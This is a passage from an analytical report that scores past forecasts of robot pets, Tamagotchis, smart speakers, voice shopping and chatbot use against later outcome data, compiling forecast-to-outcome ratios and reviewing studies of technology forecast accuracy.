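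A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a price range or minimum abilities along with the number. A forecast of "2.5 million robots that cost over $500 and act without a remote control" would have been clearly wrong.

### The end of AIBO

After the first 5,000 AIBO robot dogs, Sony offered 10,000 more in November 1999. It received 135,000 orders in ten days and chose the buyers at random. For the next sale, in February 2000, it planned to build a dog for everyone who ordered one. Eight months later, Pransky noted that Sony still hadn't released the sales figures. Pransky nevertheless thought AIBO might be "just the beginning" of home entertainment robots.

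Judging by Sony's lifetime sales, many of the 135,000 orders were probably not firm. If the 125,000 customers who missed out had all bought a dog at the next sale, Sony would have sold 140,000 by early 2000 and hardly any in the next six years. That is very unlikely, because Sony released several new models in those years. People may have ordered because they had little chance of winning the lottery and so felt they were committing to little, or because they hoped to resell the dog. The orders could therefore have overstated demand even if nobody placed duplicates at several shops.

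In January 2006, Sony announced that it would stop making AIBO by March, as part of a restructuring that also shrank its robotics unit (*Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006)). Average sales had been about 23,000 a year, far above a forecast of 1,000 but very little for a company of Sony's size.

Some owners stayed attached for much longer. A Buddhist memorial service for AIBOs took place in July 2016, ten years after production ended.

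### A robot in every home

In 2004, the UN launched *World Robotics* at a conference called "A Robot in Every Home?" (UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says*). South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home in the country by 2013, according to a 2006 article by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, quoted in Econlib (2006).

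The ministry's hope was a target with no stated probability rather than a forecast, but it can still be scored as a claim about what was achievable. South Korea had roughly 18 million households in 2013. Companies had sold about 7.2 million household and entertainment robots worldwide by the end of 2008, and the IFR expected them to sell another 11.6 million by the end of 2012, for a total of 18.8 million. To have one in every household, South Korea would have needed nearly all of these robots, including any that no longer worked.

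If the country had a tenth of the world's robots, with no more than one in each home, about 10% of its homes had one and the target was ten times too high. A tenth is a generous assumption for a country with under 1% of the world's population. The 11.6 million figure is itself a forecast, but actual sales would have had to be several times higher to change this conclusion.

Gates thought the new machines would be so specialised that "we probably will not even call them robots". But counting washing machines as robots would be too loose, because South Korea may then have met its target before the ministry announced it.

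Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry was more specific and more clearly wrong. According to MIT Technology Review, it hoped full-fledged humanoid robots would be common in middle-class homes by 2010. Some scientists outside Japan objected that strong, heavy robots would be dangerous. By 2010, the personal robots people were buying were mostly vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and toys.

Gates also cited a prediction from the Japanese Robot Association that personal robots would be worth more than $50 billion a year worldwide by 2025, up from about $5 billion. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) has the closest sales figure, nearly 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024. They would have had to sell for about $2,500 each, the price of the first AIBO, to bring in $50 billion. If the average price was $500, they brought in about $10 billion, a fifth of the prediction.

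Of those 20.1 million robots, 97% did household chores. Only 536 of the remaining 600,000 or so were for care at home. In the mid-2000s, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 28 adults at a British university about a future robot companion. Nearly all wanted it to vacuum, 79% saw it as an assistant, and fewer than 18% wanted a friend. The sample was tiny and the participants had just met a plain, mechanical-looking research robot, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would react to a more charming one. Still, the answers correctly suggested that demand for chores would exceed demand for companionship, at a time when the official survey was forecasting billions of dollars for entertainment robots.

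### Revivals and AI toys

Bandai hesitated to launch another Tamagotchi until 2004 because of its losses. It has released new ones periodically since then, along with a free phone game in 2018 and a Pokémon edition in 2019. *Controlling Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chain by BANDAI Co* describes the series as once again one of the company's top products. Automaton attributes the series' renewed success to nostalgia and new generations of children.

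Sony revived its robot dog, now spelled "aibo", in 2018 and sold 20,000 in six months. That is nearly twice the original's average sales rate, although sales are usually highest in the first months after a launch. Sony has since announced that it is ending sales of that model in Japan, according to Japan Today's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo*.

The Tamagotchi craze among the children of 1997 was a fad, but the brand has lasted because Bandai can sell the same idea to children who weren't born when the first craze ended. A forecaster who called it a fad in 1997 would have been right about the next two years, and one who declared it dead in 1999 would have been right for five years. A forecast for a single year doesn't show whether a product is a passing craze or a lasting brand, so it helps to make separate forecasts for the peak, the fall and the level at which sales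 later settle.

Sales figures don't measure how long owners keep playing. If every child stops after six weeks and a new group of children starts each year, sales will be steady even though nobody has formed a lasting habit. None of the counts of Tamagotchis, AIBOs or entertainment robots includes how many were still in use a month after purchase.

AI toys, which put a chatbot inside a doll or soft animal, are much more like AI companions than earlier virtual pets were. They will be easy to miss in robot statistics because *World Robotics* mostly counts machines that move by themselves. A talking bear that sits still could sell millions of units without appearing there. A forecast of AI toys therefore needs toy sales data or a survey of parents.

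An AI toy may also be harder to get working again than a 1997 Tamagotchi, which needs only a new battery. If the toy relies on its maker's servers, it stops responding when the maker shuts them down.

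## Voice assistant forecasts and what happened

Smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo spread much faster than interactive television had. By the start of 2020, less than five years after the Echo went on general sale, about a quarter of American adults owned a smart speaker. Some analysts forecast how many homes would have one, while others forecast what people would do with it, from browsing the web to buying groceries. The ownership forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, mostly by less than a factor of two. The forecasts of behaviour were probably all too high, though few can be scored exactly.

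### How many people have a speaker

NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Winter 2019* (2020) has the best early figures. The share of American adults who owned a smart speaker was 7% in January 2017, 18% that December, 21% a year later and 24% at the end of 2019. The later polls reached only about 1,000 adults each, so a rise of three points in one year could be noise, but the rise from 18% to 24% probably isn't. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Edison's current survey, *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), which runs online and includes children from age 12.

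A government survey of home energy use gives a much larger and more detailed count. In EIA's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), 47.1 million of 132.5 million American homes, or 36%, had at least one smart speaker.

Pew Research Center's figure for February 2026 is almost the same. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults "Do you have any of the following?" and listed "a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo or Apple Homepod". Of these, 35% had one, 64% didn't and 1% weren't sure. Respondents could answer yes without having bought the speaker, plugged it in or talked to it.

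The share of adults with a speaker isn't quite the same as the share of homes with one, because bigger households are more likely to have a speaker. In the EIA table, 28% of people living alone had one, compared with 46% of four-person homes. About 39% of Americans therefore lived with a speaker in 2024. Some of them would probably answer no to Pew's question because the speaker belongs to someone else in the house. Even so, the two surveys together suggest that ownership has levelled off at a little over a third.

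### Forecasts of ownership

The consulting firm Activate forecast in 2016 that the United States would have 21.4 million smart speakers by 2020, according to lists of statistics such as Skunkworks (2017), but the number may originally have counted households. The forecast was too low in either case. At 24% ownership, about 30 million homes had a speaker at the start of 2020, so if Activate meant households, the ratio of forecast to outcome was 0.7. Retail Dive reports an average of 2.6 speakers in each of these homes, or about 78 million in total, so if Activate meant speakers, the ratio was 0.27.

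On 3 October 2016, Gartner (2016) forecast that 3.3% of the world's households, or about 70 million, would have a smart speaker by 2020. There is no worldwide household count to check the forecast against. Deloitte cites a July 2018 article that expected 100 million speakers to be in use worldwide by the end of that year. At two speakers per home, that would be 50 million homes, with two more years of growth before the end of 2020. Gartner's forecast was probably about right or too low.

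In this announcement, Gartner expected that, among households with a speaker, 75% would have one, 20% would have two and 5% would have three or more. The trade site Voicebot, relying on an account in Inside Radio, took the first number to mean that 75% of all American homes would have a speaker, a much bolder forecast that Gartner apparently never made. Its article, *Gartner Predicts 75% of US Households will Have Smart Speakers by 2020*, calculated that ownership would have to grow tenfold in four years and that 258 million Americans would have access to a speaker. The three percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for homes without a speaker, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake without finding the original. The misread forecast was 3.1 times too high, so anyone who scored Gartner from this article would count one of its more cautious forecasts among its worst.

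Forecasts made in 2017 were more optimistic. In November, Juniper Research predicted that over 70 million American homes, or 55%, would have smart speakers by 2022, according to Digital TV News' *Amazon Echo & Google Home to be in over 50%* (2017). Forrester forecast 66.3 million homes by 2022, which Voicebot's *Forrester Smart Speaker Forecast* converts to 51%.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Nearest outcome | Forecast-to-outcome ratio |
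|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate: 21.4 million, if it meant US homes | 2016 | 2020 | About 30 million | 0.7 |
| Activate: 21.4 million, if it meant US speakers | 2016 | 2020 | About 78 million | 0.27 |
| Gartner: 3.3% of the world's homes | 2016 | 2020 | No direct count | Probably 1 or lower |
| Forrester: 51% of US homes | 2017 | 2022 | 36% in 2024 | 1.4 |
| Juniper: 55% of US homes | 2017 | 2022 | 36% in 2024 | 1.5 |

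The last two ratios use an outcome from two years after the due date, which favors the forecasters unless ownership fell over those two years. If ownership had risen three points a year from 24% in 2019, it would have reached 33% at the end of 2022, and the ratios would be slightly higher than those in the table.

Forecasts went from too low to too high within about a year. Forecasters in 2016 had only the Echo's first sales as evidence. Ownership then rose by 11 points during 2017, and forecasts made late that year assumed fast growth would continue. To reach 55% by the end of 2022, ownership had to rise by more than seven points a year, but over the next two years it rose by about three. Gartner also became more optimistic. In October 2016 it expected worldwide spending on these speakers to reach $2.1 billion in 2020, and ten months later Gartner (2017) expected $3.52 billion in 2021.

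Activate was one of the few forecasters in this field to consider where growth would stop. Nusca's *Smart Speaker Sales Will Eventually Hit a Wall* (2017) reports that Activate's chief executive, Michael Wolf, told a conference in October 2017 that sales would climb rapidly for about two years and then peak. MediaPost gives the peak as 41 million units in 2019 but doesn't make clear which countries this covers, so both the number and the year are hard to check. The general idea that sales would peak was sound. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments of smart speakers and displays will fall by 6% in 2026, partly because owners are keeping their old ones for longer.

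### 157 million speakers

The figures used to check forecasts can also be wrong. NPR and Edison Research estimated that American homes had 157 million smart speakers in 2019, and someone could easily use that estimate to conclude that Juniper's forecast of 175 million devices by 2022 was nearly right.

The EIA table makes this very hard to believe. In 2024, 22.7 million homes had one speaker, 11.2 million had two and 13.3 million had three or more. The first two groups had about 45 million speakers in total. For the overall total to reach 157 million, homes in the third group would have needed more than eight each, five years after NPR's estimate. If they had five each, which is already a lot, the total was about 112 million and Juniper's forecast was 1.6 times the actual number. If they had only three each, the total was about 85 million, the lowest consistent with the table, and the forecast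 was 2.1 times the actual number.

The likely explanation is that the number of individual owners was mistakenly multiplied by a household average. About 60 million adults owned a speaker, and speaker-owning households had an average of 2.6. Multiplying the two gives 156 million. But if a couple share three speakers and each say they own a speaker, this method counts six. The same multiplication also roughly reproduces NPR's total for 2018.

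### What owners did with them

In December 2018, 29% of smart speaker owners used their speaker several times a day, 24% used it nearly every day, and 16% never used it, according to NPR's *Smart Audio Report Winter 2018* (2020). Since 21% of adults owned a speaker at the time, about 11% of adults used one daily or nearly so, and about 3% owned one but never used it. Counting every owner as a daily user would have made daily use look nearly twice as high as it was.

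The Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* found that owners mostly used voice assistants for basic tasks, and that more complex tasks frustrated many of them.

In June 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that by 2019 voice assistants would be the main way of controlling connected home services in at least 25% of households in developed economies. According to the EIA survey, half of the American homes with a smart speaker in 2024 didn't use it to control any other device. The other half, 23.4 million homes, made up 18% of all American homes. Only 10% of all homes used a speaker to control lighting.

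This test is partial because it covers one country and leaves out assistants on phones, which Gartner included. However, it favors the forecast by measuring use five years after the target date and counting any home that turns on even one lamp by voice. Gartner's 25% was probably well above the true figure for 2019.

In December of the same year, Gartner (2016) predicted that assistants would handle 20% of all smartphone interactions by 2019. Nobody publishes a count of these, but the 2018 survey cited by Adviso, in which 23% of American mobile users used voice every day, allows a rough check. If everyone uses their phone equally often and we ignore the few requests from occasional voice users, the forecast required daily voice users to do 87% of everything on their phones by voice, including scrolling, messaging and taking photographs. It must have been several times too high.

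### Browsing without a screen

On 18 October 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen" by 2020. It argued that speakers such as the Echo would extend browsing to times when people's hands and eyes were busy, such as when driving, cooking or exercising.

The wording soon changed, as it did with the claim that half of all searches would be by voice. MediaPost's *Gartner Predicts 30% Of Searches Without A Screen In 4 Years* replaced "browsing sessions" with "searches", and the Skunkworks list copied that version. A search is usually one question, while a browsing session may include a dozen pages, so the two percentages could be very different.

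Gartner did attach some checkpoints to this forecast, which is unusual. ISE Magazine's *Surviving Digital Disruption Storm Winds* (2017) reprints five of them, all for the end of 2017:

- More than 5 million iPhone users would talk to their devices through AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones.
- Screenless devices such as the Echo would be in more than 10 million homes.
- Companies that help businesses adapt their information for voice would earn more than $250 million a year.
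- 5% of consumer websites would have an audio interface.
- In common sales and service calls, people would find it difficult to tell a machine from a human.

Speaker ownership easily met the second checkpoint. It was 18% in December 2017, or more than 20 million homes, about twice the number Gartner had named. A client who checked only this figure would have become more confident in the 30% forecast, although it measured only how many people had bought a speaker, not whether they browsed with it. The fifth checkpoint was much closer to what had to happen for the forecast to come true, and the speakers of 2017 fell far short of it.

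The 30% forecast can't be checked directly, because nobody measures conversations with a speaker and visits to websites on the same scale. But smart speaker ownership limits how high the share could have been. If everyone browsed equally often, and every American who had a smart speaker at the start of 2020 had stopped using screens, only 24% of browsing would have been screenless.

The forecast was wrong by a large factor, though the exact size can't be calculated, even on the most favourable assumption, that voice adds new sessions instead of replacing old ones. Suppose the average adult has ten browsing sessions a day with a screen. For screenless sessions to make up 30% of the total, the average adult would need 4.3 of them a day on top of those ten. If they all came from near-daily speaker users, about 13% of adults by then, each of those users would need about 34 a day. Earphones and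 cars would lower that number somewhat, but most requests to a speaker are for things like music or a timer, which few people would call browsing.

### More conversations with bots than with a spouse

TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse* reports another prediction from the same Gartner conference, that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. This prediction isn't among the ten in Gartner's press release, and it seems to have been a vivid way to introduce the forecast about screenless browsing.

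People still repeated the forecast, and it can be partly judged. If "the average person" means a typical one, the forecast failed. By the end of 2019, three quarters of American adults had no smart speaker, and only about 7% talked to one several times a day. Phone assistants and customer-service bots add to this, but probably not enough for a typical person to have talked to bots more often than to their spouse.

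Unmarried people have no conversations with a spouse, so a single request to a bot for the weather would make Gartner's forecast true for them. Gartner also didn't define a conversation, so setting a timer could count the same as talking with a spouse over dinner, though the two are hardly comparable.

Chatbots built on large language models allow a later test of the prediction. In Pew's 2026 survey, 24% of American adults used a chatbot at least once a day, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. Six years after the prediction's due date, some of that 16% may well talk to bots more than to their spouse, though Pew didn't ask how many conversations they had with anyone. But 51% of adults didn't use these chatbots at all, so the prediction may be true only of a minority.

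### Voice shopping

OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast in February 2018 that voice shopping in the United States would grow from about $2 billion a year to $40 billion in 2022, which meant spending would more than double every year. Around 2019, Deloitte described voice as "poised to surpass mobile as the preferred digital shopping interface".

There is no reliable total for voice sales in 2022, partly because Amazon doesn't publish its own. Estimates of the number of buyers also differ widely. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year. But the research firm eMarketer estimated that 34.7 million Americans would buy something through a smart speaker in 2020, rising to 38 million in 2021, according to Media Confidential (2020). The 2020 figure is 58% of the 60 million adults who owned a speaker.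 The share can't plausibly have risen that much in two years, so the sources must have defined a purchase or a buyer differently, or one was badly wrong.

OC&C's forecast looks too high even with the larger number, 38 million people. To reach $40 billion, each of them would have had to spend about $1,050 a year by voice. If they spent $100 each, which is a guess, the total was $3.8 billion, less than a tenth of the forecast.

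Deloitte's own report gives a good reason not to shop by voice. Shoppers using a voice device can't see the range of products, and someone who asks it to "buy butter" may leave the choice of brand, and even of shop, to the device. Deloitte presented this mainly as a risk for brands, but it is also a problem for shoppers, who can compare twenty products on a screen in the time a speaker takes to read out two. Reordering the same dog food by voice avoids the problem, but the market for reorders is much smaller.

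Juniper's advertising forecast had a similar weakness. Juniper expected companies to spend nearly $19 billion worldwide on voice assistant advertising by 2022. Its own researcher, James Moar, warned that speech leaves room for fewer adverts than other media and that many requests have nothing to do with products. No matching data on actual spending is available, so we can't calculate a ratio for this forecast.

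The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. This is only indirect evidence of Alexa's finances, because the loss covers Kindles, Fire TV sticks and other products as well as Echo speakers. Amazon had sold the speakers cheaply, hoping to earn money from what people did with them, mainly shopping. The low prices helped make the ownership forecasts nearly right, but the expected purchases mostly didn't follow. France's free Minitel terminals had produced a similar gap between the number installed and how much people used them.

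### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Amazon began releasing Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in the United States in early 2025. It is free with an Amazon Prime subscription. Amazon has said people have two to three times as many conversations with it as with the old Alexa. The claim is plausible, but the company hasn't published the supporting data, and the first users had chosen to try the new version, so they may have been unusually keen.

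The new software addresses a real complaint. Battelle Media's *Finally, Voice Interfaces For The Home (Predictions 2026, #6)* recounts how its author bought four smart speakers about ten years ago and came to "kind of hate them" because they failed at questions as simple as what time a baseball game started. It predicts that home voice assistants will finally become good in 2026. One household's experience is weak evidence, but it matches what the Reuters Institute found in 2018.

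If people held back only because assistants understood them poorly, the 2016 forecasts were merely early. Gartner's optimism depended on better software, and it expected that by 2020 an assistant could hold a conversation that satisfied its users. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Gartner was only two or three years early on this technical point. People also took up the function, with 42% of American adults in Pew's survey using chatbots to search for information.

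But they mostly did so through a different product, chatbots, which run on phones and computers. Pew didn't ask whether people typed or spoke to them. When Pew asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots and 2% named virtual assistants. Better software hasn't revived the speaker market. In May 2026, more than a year after Alexa+ appeared, TechInsights replaced its forecast of modest growth with one of decline, citing competition from assistants on phones and tablets as one reason. Use of Alexa+ could still rise without new sales, because it works on most Echo speakers that people already own.

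| Forecast | Early or wrong? |
|---|---|
| Juniper: speakers in 55% of US homes by 2022 | At least three years early, and wrong if ownership stays near 35% |
| Gartner: 30% of browsing without a screen by 2020 | Wrong so far; people ask questions in ordinary language, but mostly on a screen |
| Gartner: more conversations with bots than with a spouse by 2020 | Wrong for most people, possibly early for a minority |
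| OC&C: $40 billion of voice shopping by 2022 | Wrong for 2022; no public sales figures show whether Alexa+ is changing this |

The screenless forecast is the hardest to defend as merely early. It rested entirely on the idea that people would want to do without the screen, and the most popular conversational software of 2026 still uses one.

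## The size and direction of the errors across all four media

There is enough evidence to judge the direction of the error for 26 forecasts across the four media. Twenty were too high and six were too low. For 21 of the 26, there is also enough evidence to calculate the ratio of forecast to outcome.

When the evidence gives a range, or two readings seem equally natural, the table uses the geometric midpoint, so GTE's 2.3 to 8 becomes 4.3. When the evidence gives only a limit, the table uses that limit. A forecast that several people repeated counts once. In the last column, "good" means the outcome figure measures the forecast quantity at about the right date, "fair" means it measures a close substitute, and "poor" means it rests partly on an assumption or covers a different category.

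| Forecaster | Made | Quantity | Due | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six videotex forecasts (median) | 1980s | US households subscribing | 1990 | 9 million | 1 million | 9 | Fair |
| Cablevision | 1995 | Customers offered video on demand | 1995 | All | None | Too high, no value | Good |
| Time Warner | 1995 | Subscribers on its network | 1998 | 7.65 million | None | Too high, no value | Good |
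| GTE | 1995 | US homes with interactive TV | 2003 | Up to 60%, read as 60% | 7–26% | 4.3 | Poor |
| Myers | About 2000 | Interactive TV advertising | 2005 | $215 million | $50 million | 4.3 | Poor |
| Forrester | About 2000 | Interactive TV advertising | 2005 | $17 billion | $50 million | 340 | Poor |
| Forrester | About 2000 | US homes able to interact with video | 2005 | 65 million | 29.8 million | 2.2 | Poor |
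| Forrester | About 2000 | Recorder users | 2005 | 53 million | 18.7 million homes | 2.8 | Fair |
| Gartner | 2007 | Internet users with a "second life" | 2011 | 80% | 23% | 3.4 | Poor |
| Unknown, via GigaOm | 2007 | People in virtual worlds | 2011 | 50–60 million | 70–140 million | 0.56 | Poor |
| Strategy Analytics | 2008 | Virtual world registrants | 2017 | 1 billion | Over 1.4 billion | 0.71 | Fair |
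| Gartner | 2022 | People spending an hour a day in the metaverse | 2026 | 25% | At most 5.9% | 4.2 | Poor |
| Bandai | 1996 | Tamagotchis sold | 1996 | 300,000 | 450,000 | 0.67 | Good |
| Bandai | 1997 | Tamagotchis made, as a sales forecast | 1999 | 42.5 million | 40 million | 1.06 | Fair |
| UNECE and IFR | 1999 | Entertainment robots | 2002 | 1,000 | At least 15,000 | 0.07 | Good |
| UNECE and IFR | 2004 | Entertainment robots, new sales | 2007 | 2.5 million | 2.1 million | 1.2 | Fair |
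| UNECE and IFR | 2004 | Value of those robots | 2007 | $4 billion | $640 million | 6.3 | Poor |
| UNECE and IFR | 2005 | Entertainment robots, new sales | 2008 | 2.5 million | 1.9 million | 1.3 | Good |
| Activate | 2016 | US smart speakers, or homes with one | 2020 | 21.4 million | 78 million, or 30 million | 0.43 | Poor |
| Gartner | 2016 | World's homes with a speaker | 2020 | 3.3% | No direct count | Probably 1 or lower | Poor |
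| Gartner | 2016 | Homes run mainly by voice | 2019 | 25% | At most 18% | 1.4 | Poor |
| Gartner | 2016 | Smartphone interactions through assistants | 2019 | 20% | Several times lower | Too high, no value | Poor |
| Gartner | 2016 | Browsing without a screen | 2020 | 30% | Far lower | Too high, no value | Poor |
| Forrester | 2017 | US homes with a speaker | 2022 | 51% | 36% | 1.4 | Fair |
| Juniper | 2017 | US homes with a speaker | 2022 | 55% | 36% | 1.5 | Fair |
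| OC&C | 2018 | US voice shopping | 2022 | $40 billion | $3.8 billion | 10.5 | Poor |

GTE's ratio is rough, but its direction is clear. TVWeek's *ITV in 2003* (2002) reported that OpenTV, an interactive television software company, had just laid off nearly half of its 670 employees. In the year GTE had named, the local business paper BizWest ran an article titled *Interactive TV still more promise than reality* (2003).

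Three more forecasts set a ceiling or a floor, and all three held: SRI's for video on demand in 1997, Gartner's for homes with screenless devices in 2017, and George Colony's for interactive television. Colony, the head of Forrester, said in 1995 that interactive television would not get past "5 or 6 percent" in the 1990s, according to a record at Elon University. No US count for 1999 matches his claim exactly, but the Taipei Times cites an IDC estimate that 7.2% of Western European households had access to interactive television at the end of 2000, and analysts put the United States about 18 months behind.

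Another 19 forecasts have no score:

- Twelve lack matching outcome data: Myers's two revenue totals for 2006, Forrester's $25 billion, TCI's plan for 1996, Strategy Analytics' active share and two revenue figures, Gartner's 70% of organisations in virtual worlds and two figures for speaker spending, Juniper's $19 billion of voice advertising, and Ng's 50% of searches.
- Six are too loosely worded: Bell Atlantic's on viewing habits, SRI's 10% limit on home applications, the 2008 expert scenario, Gartner's on organisations "ready for metaverse" and on talking to bots more than to a spouse, and Activate's sales peak.
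- Zuckerberg's billion people in the metaverse isn't due yet.

The 77% share of forecasts that were too high leaves out 18 forecasts that have come due. Including them would put the share between 45%, if none of them was too high, and 86%, if all of them were.

### Medians and spread

The median ratio for the 21 forecasts with a ratio is 1.5 (a log error of 0.42). The middle half of the ratios runs from 1.06 to 4.3 (log errors of 0.06 to 1.46). Ignoring direction, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.3.

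These figures make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because they leave out services that never launched. The other five forecasts lack exact ratios, but a median depends only on order, so it can include them, with four near the top and Gartner's forecast for the world's homes near the bottom. The median ratio for all 26 forecasts is then 2.5, a log error of 0.91.

| Group | Forecasts | Too high | Too low | Median ratio |
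|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 20 | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Quantity** | | | | |
| Ownership, sales or availability | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Accounts, subscribers or users | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Habitual use | 4 | 4 | 0 | Only two have a ratio: 1.4 and 4.2 |
| Money | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8.1 |
| **Forecaster** | | | | |
| Sellers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Research and consulting firms | 15 | 12 | 3 | 2.8 |
| UNECE and IFR | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
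| Mixed or unknown | 2 | 1 | 1 | Too few |
| **Years ahead** | | | | |
| Three or fewer | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Four or five | 13 | 10 | 3 | 2.8 |
| More than five | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 |

The sample has only 26 forecasts, and they aren't independent, because Gartner, Forrester and the UNECE robot survey made 14 of them. If each of the 14 forecasters counts once, by the direction of most of its forecasts, ten forecast too high, three forecast too low and Bandai split evenly. A split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time if errors in either direction were equally likely.

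All eight interactive television forecasts were too high. Without them, the median falls from 2.5 to about 1.4, so much of the apparent optimism comes from one medium. Removing Forrester's advertising forecast changes the median less, but it cuts the average log error from 0.78 to 0.53, equivalent to a fall from 2.2 to 1.7 as a ratio.

The quality of the outcome data matters just as much. Among forecasts with a ratio, the 10 with good or fair data have a median of 1.25, and the 11 with poor data have a median of 4.2. The difference could be because devices are easier to count and forecast than behaviour. It could also be because the scorer's assumptions inflated some of the errors.

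The table excludes household robots, such as vacuum cleaners, because they aren't pets. This leaves out three UNECE and IFR forecasts, the Japanese Robot Association's $50 billion forecast and South Korea's target of a robot in every home. Including them would lower the overall median only from 2.5 to 2.4.

### Which patterns the table supports

The monetary forecasts were too high in all four cases. Two of the outcomes depend on guessed prices or spending, but both forecasts would still be too high if the true amounts were five times the guesses. The table is good evidence for the direction of the errors but very weak evidence for the median of 8.1.

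Forecasts of habitual use were also too high in all four cases. But Gartner made all four, so we can't tell from the table whether this is a general tendency or one firm's habit. The best evidence for a general tendency is that in 2016 Gartner's forecast of how many homes would own a speaker was about right or too low, while its three forecasts of how much people would use voice were too high.

Early device forecasts were often too low. Examples are Bandai's first forecast, the robot survey's 1999 forecast, and the 2016 forecasts by Activate and Gartner, all made within about a year and a half of a successful launch. The next forecasts for the same kinds of product were too high, though Bandai's was only slightly so. This pattern is of limited use in forecasting a new product, because all three products were hits. Early forecasts for videotex and interactive television were too high, and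 a forecaster can't know in advance whether a new product will be a hit.

The ratios can't show whether a function arrived later through a different product, as happened to some extent with videotex, GTE's service and smart speakers. Three related cases are reason enough to check for this, but too few to estimate how often it happens.

Few forecasts were sceptical, and the two with checkable numbers, SRI's and Colony's, were right. However, SRI's ceiling wasn't hard to stay under. Low forecasts can also be very wrong. The robot survey's forecast of 1,000 entertainment robots had the second largest error among the forecasts with a ratio.

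Errors were larger for forecasts made further ahead, but the table is weak evidence that the longer horizon caused the difference. Four of the ten shortest-range forecasts come from the robot survey, and only three forecasts were for more than five years ahead. The evidence for differences between types of forecaster is no stronger, since the sellers' median would drop from 4.3 to 1.06 without the two cable services that never launched on time.

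### Technology forecasts in general

Researchers have scored much larger collections of technology forecasts, though mostly by asking whether something happened, rather than how many people took it up.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges rated each forecast from 1, "a truly remarkable prediction", to 5, "What were they thinking?", and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the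 estimates, which Muehlhauser reads as extreme overconfidence.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the number of years ahead had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The study covered 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still succeed. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up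 to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435, of which 35% succeeded. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) succeeded. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts 16%, compared with 21% for a simulated random guess. The sample included Kahn and Wiener's book, where 12 of 32 forecasts succeeded. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no effect of forecast length on accuracy, perhaps because even the shortest forecasts looked ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, was unimpressed by the random guess as a benchmark and found the results hard to learn from (*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr)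 forecasts tend to be*).

Both studies report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is compatible with the tendency of interactive media forecasts to be too high, because timing errors can be measured only for events that happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's analysis. Many of the rest were presumably too optimistic about the date, so leaving them out makes the forecasts look less optimistic than they were, as leaving Time Warner's network out of a median would.

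*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a far higher success rate. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, giving them an average of 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87 and those about physical technology 0.65. But a technology passed if a tested system existed anywhere, was on sale, or was in experimental use. Kott and Perconti avoided using adoption as a test because it reflects market conditions as well as technical progress.

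At the other extreme, Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives the futurist Ray Kurzweil a success rate of 7%. The rates range from 7% to 76%, so the scoring rule and the choice of forecasts matter at least as much as the forecasters' skill.

Experts and experienced forecasters in the most recent study underestimated AI progress, whereas most of the errors in interactive media were overestimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either subject experts or "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. On MATH, a mathematics test for language models, experts had given the result that occurred a 21.4% chance and superforecasters 9.3%,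 according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These were forecasts of what AI would be able to do, not of how many people would use it.

### Did interactive media do worse?

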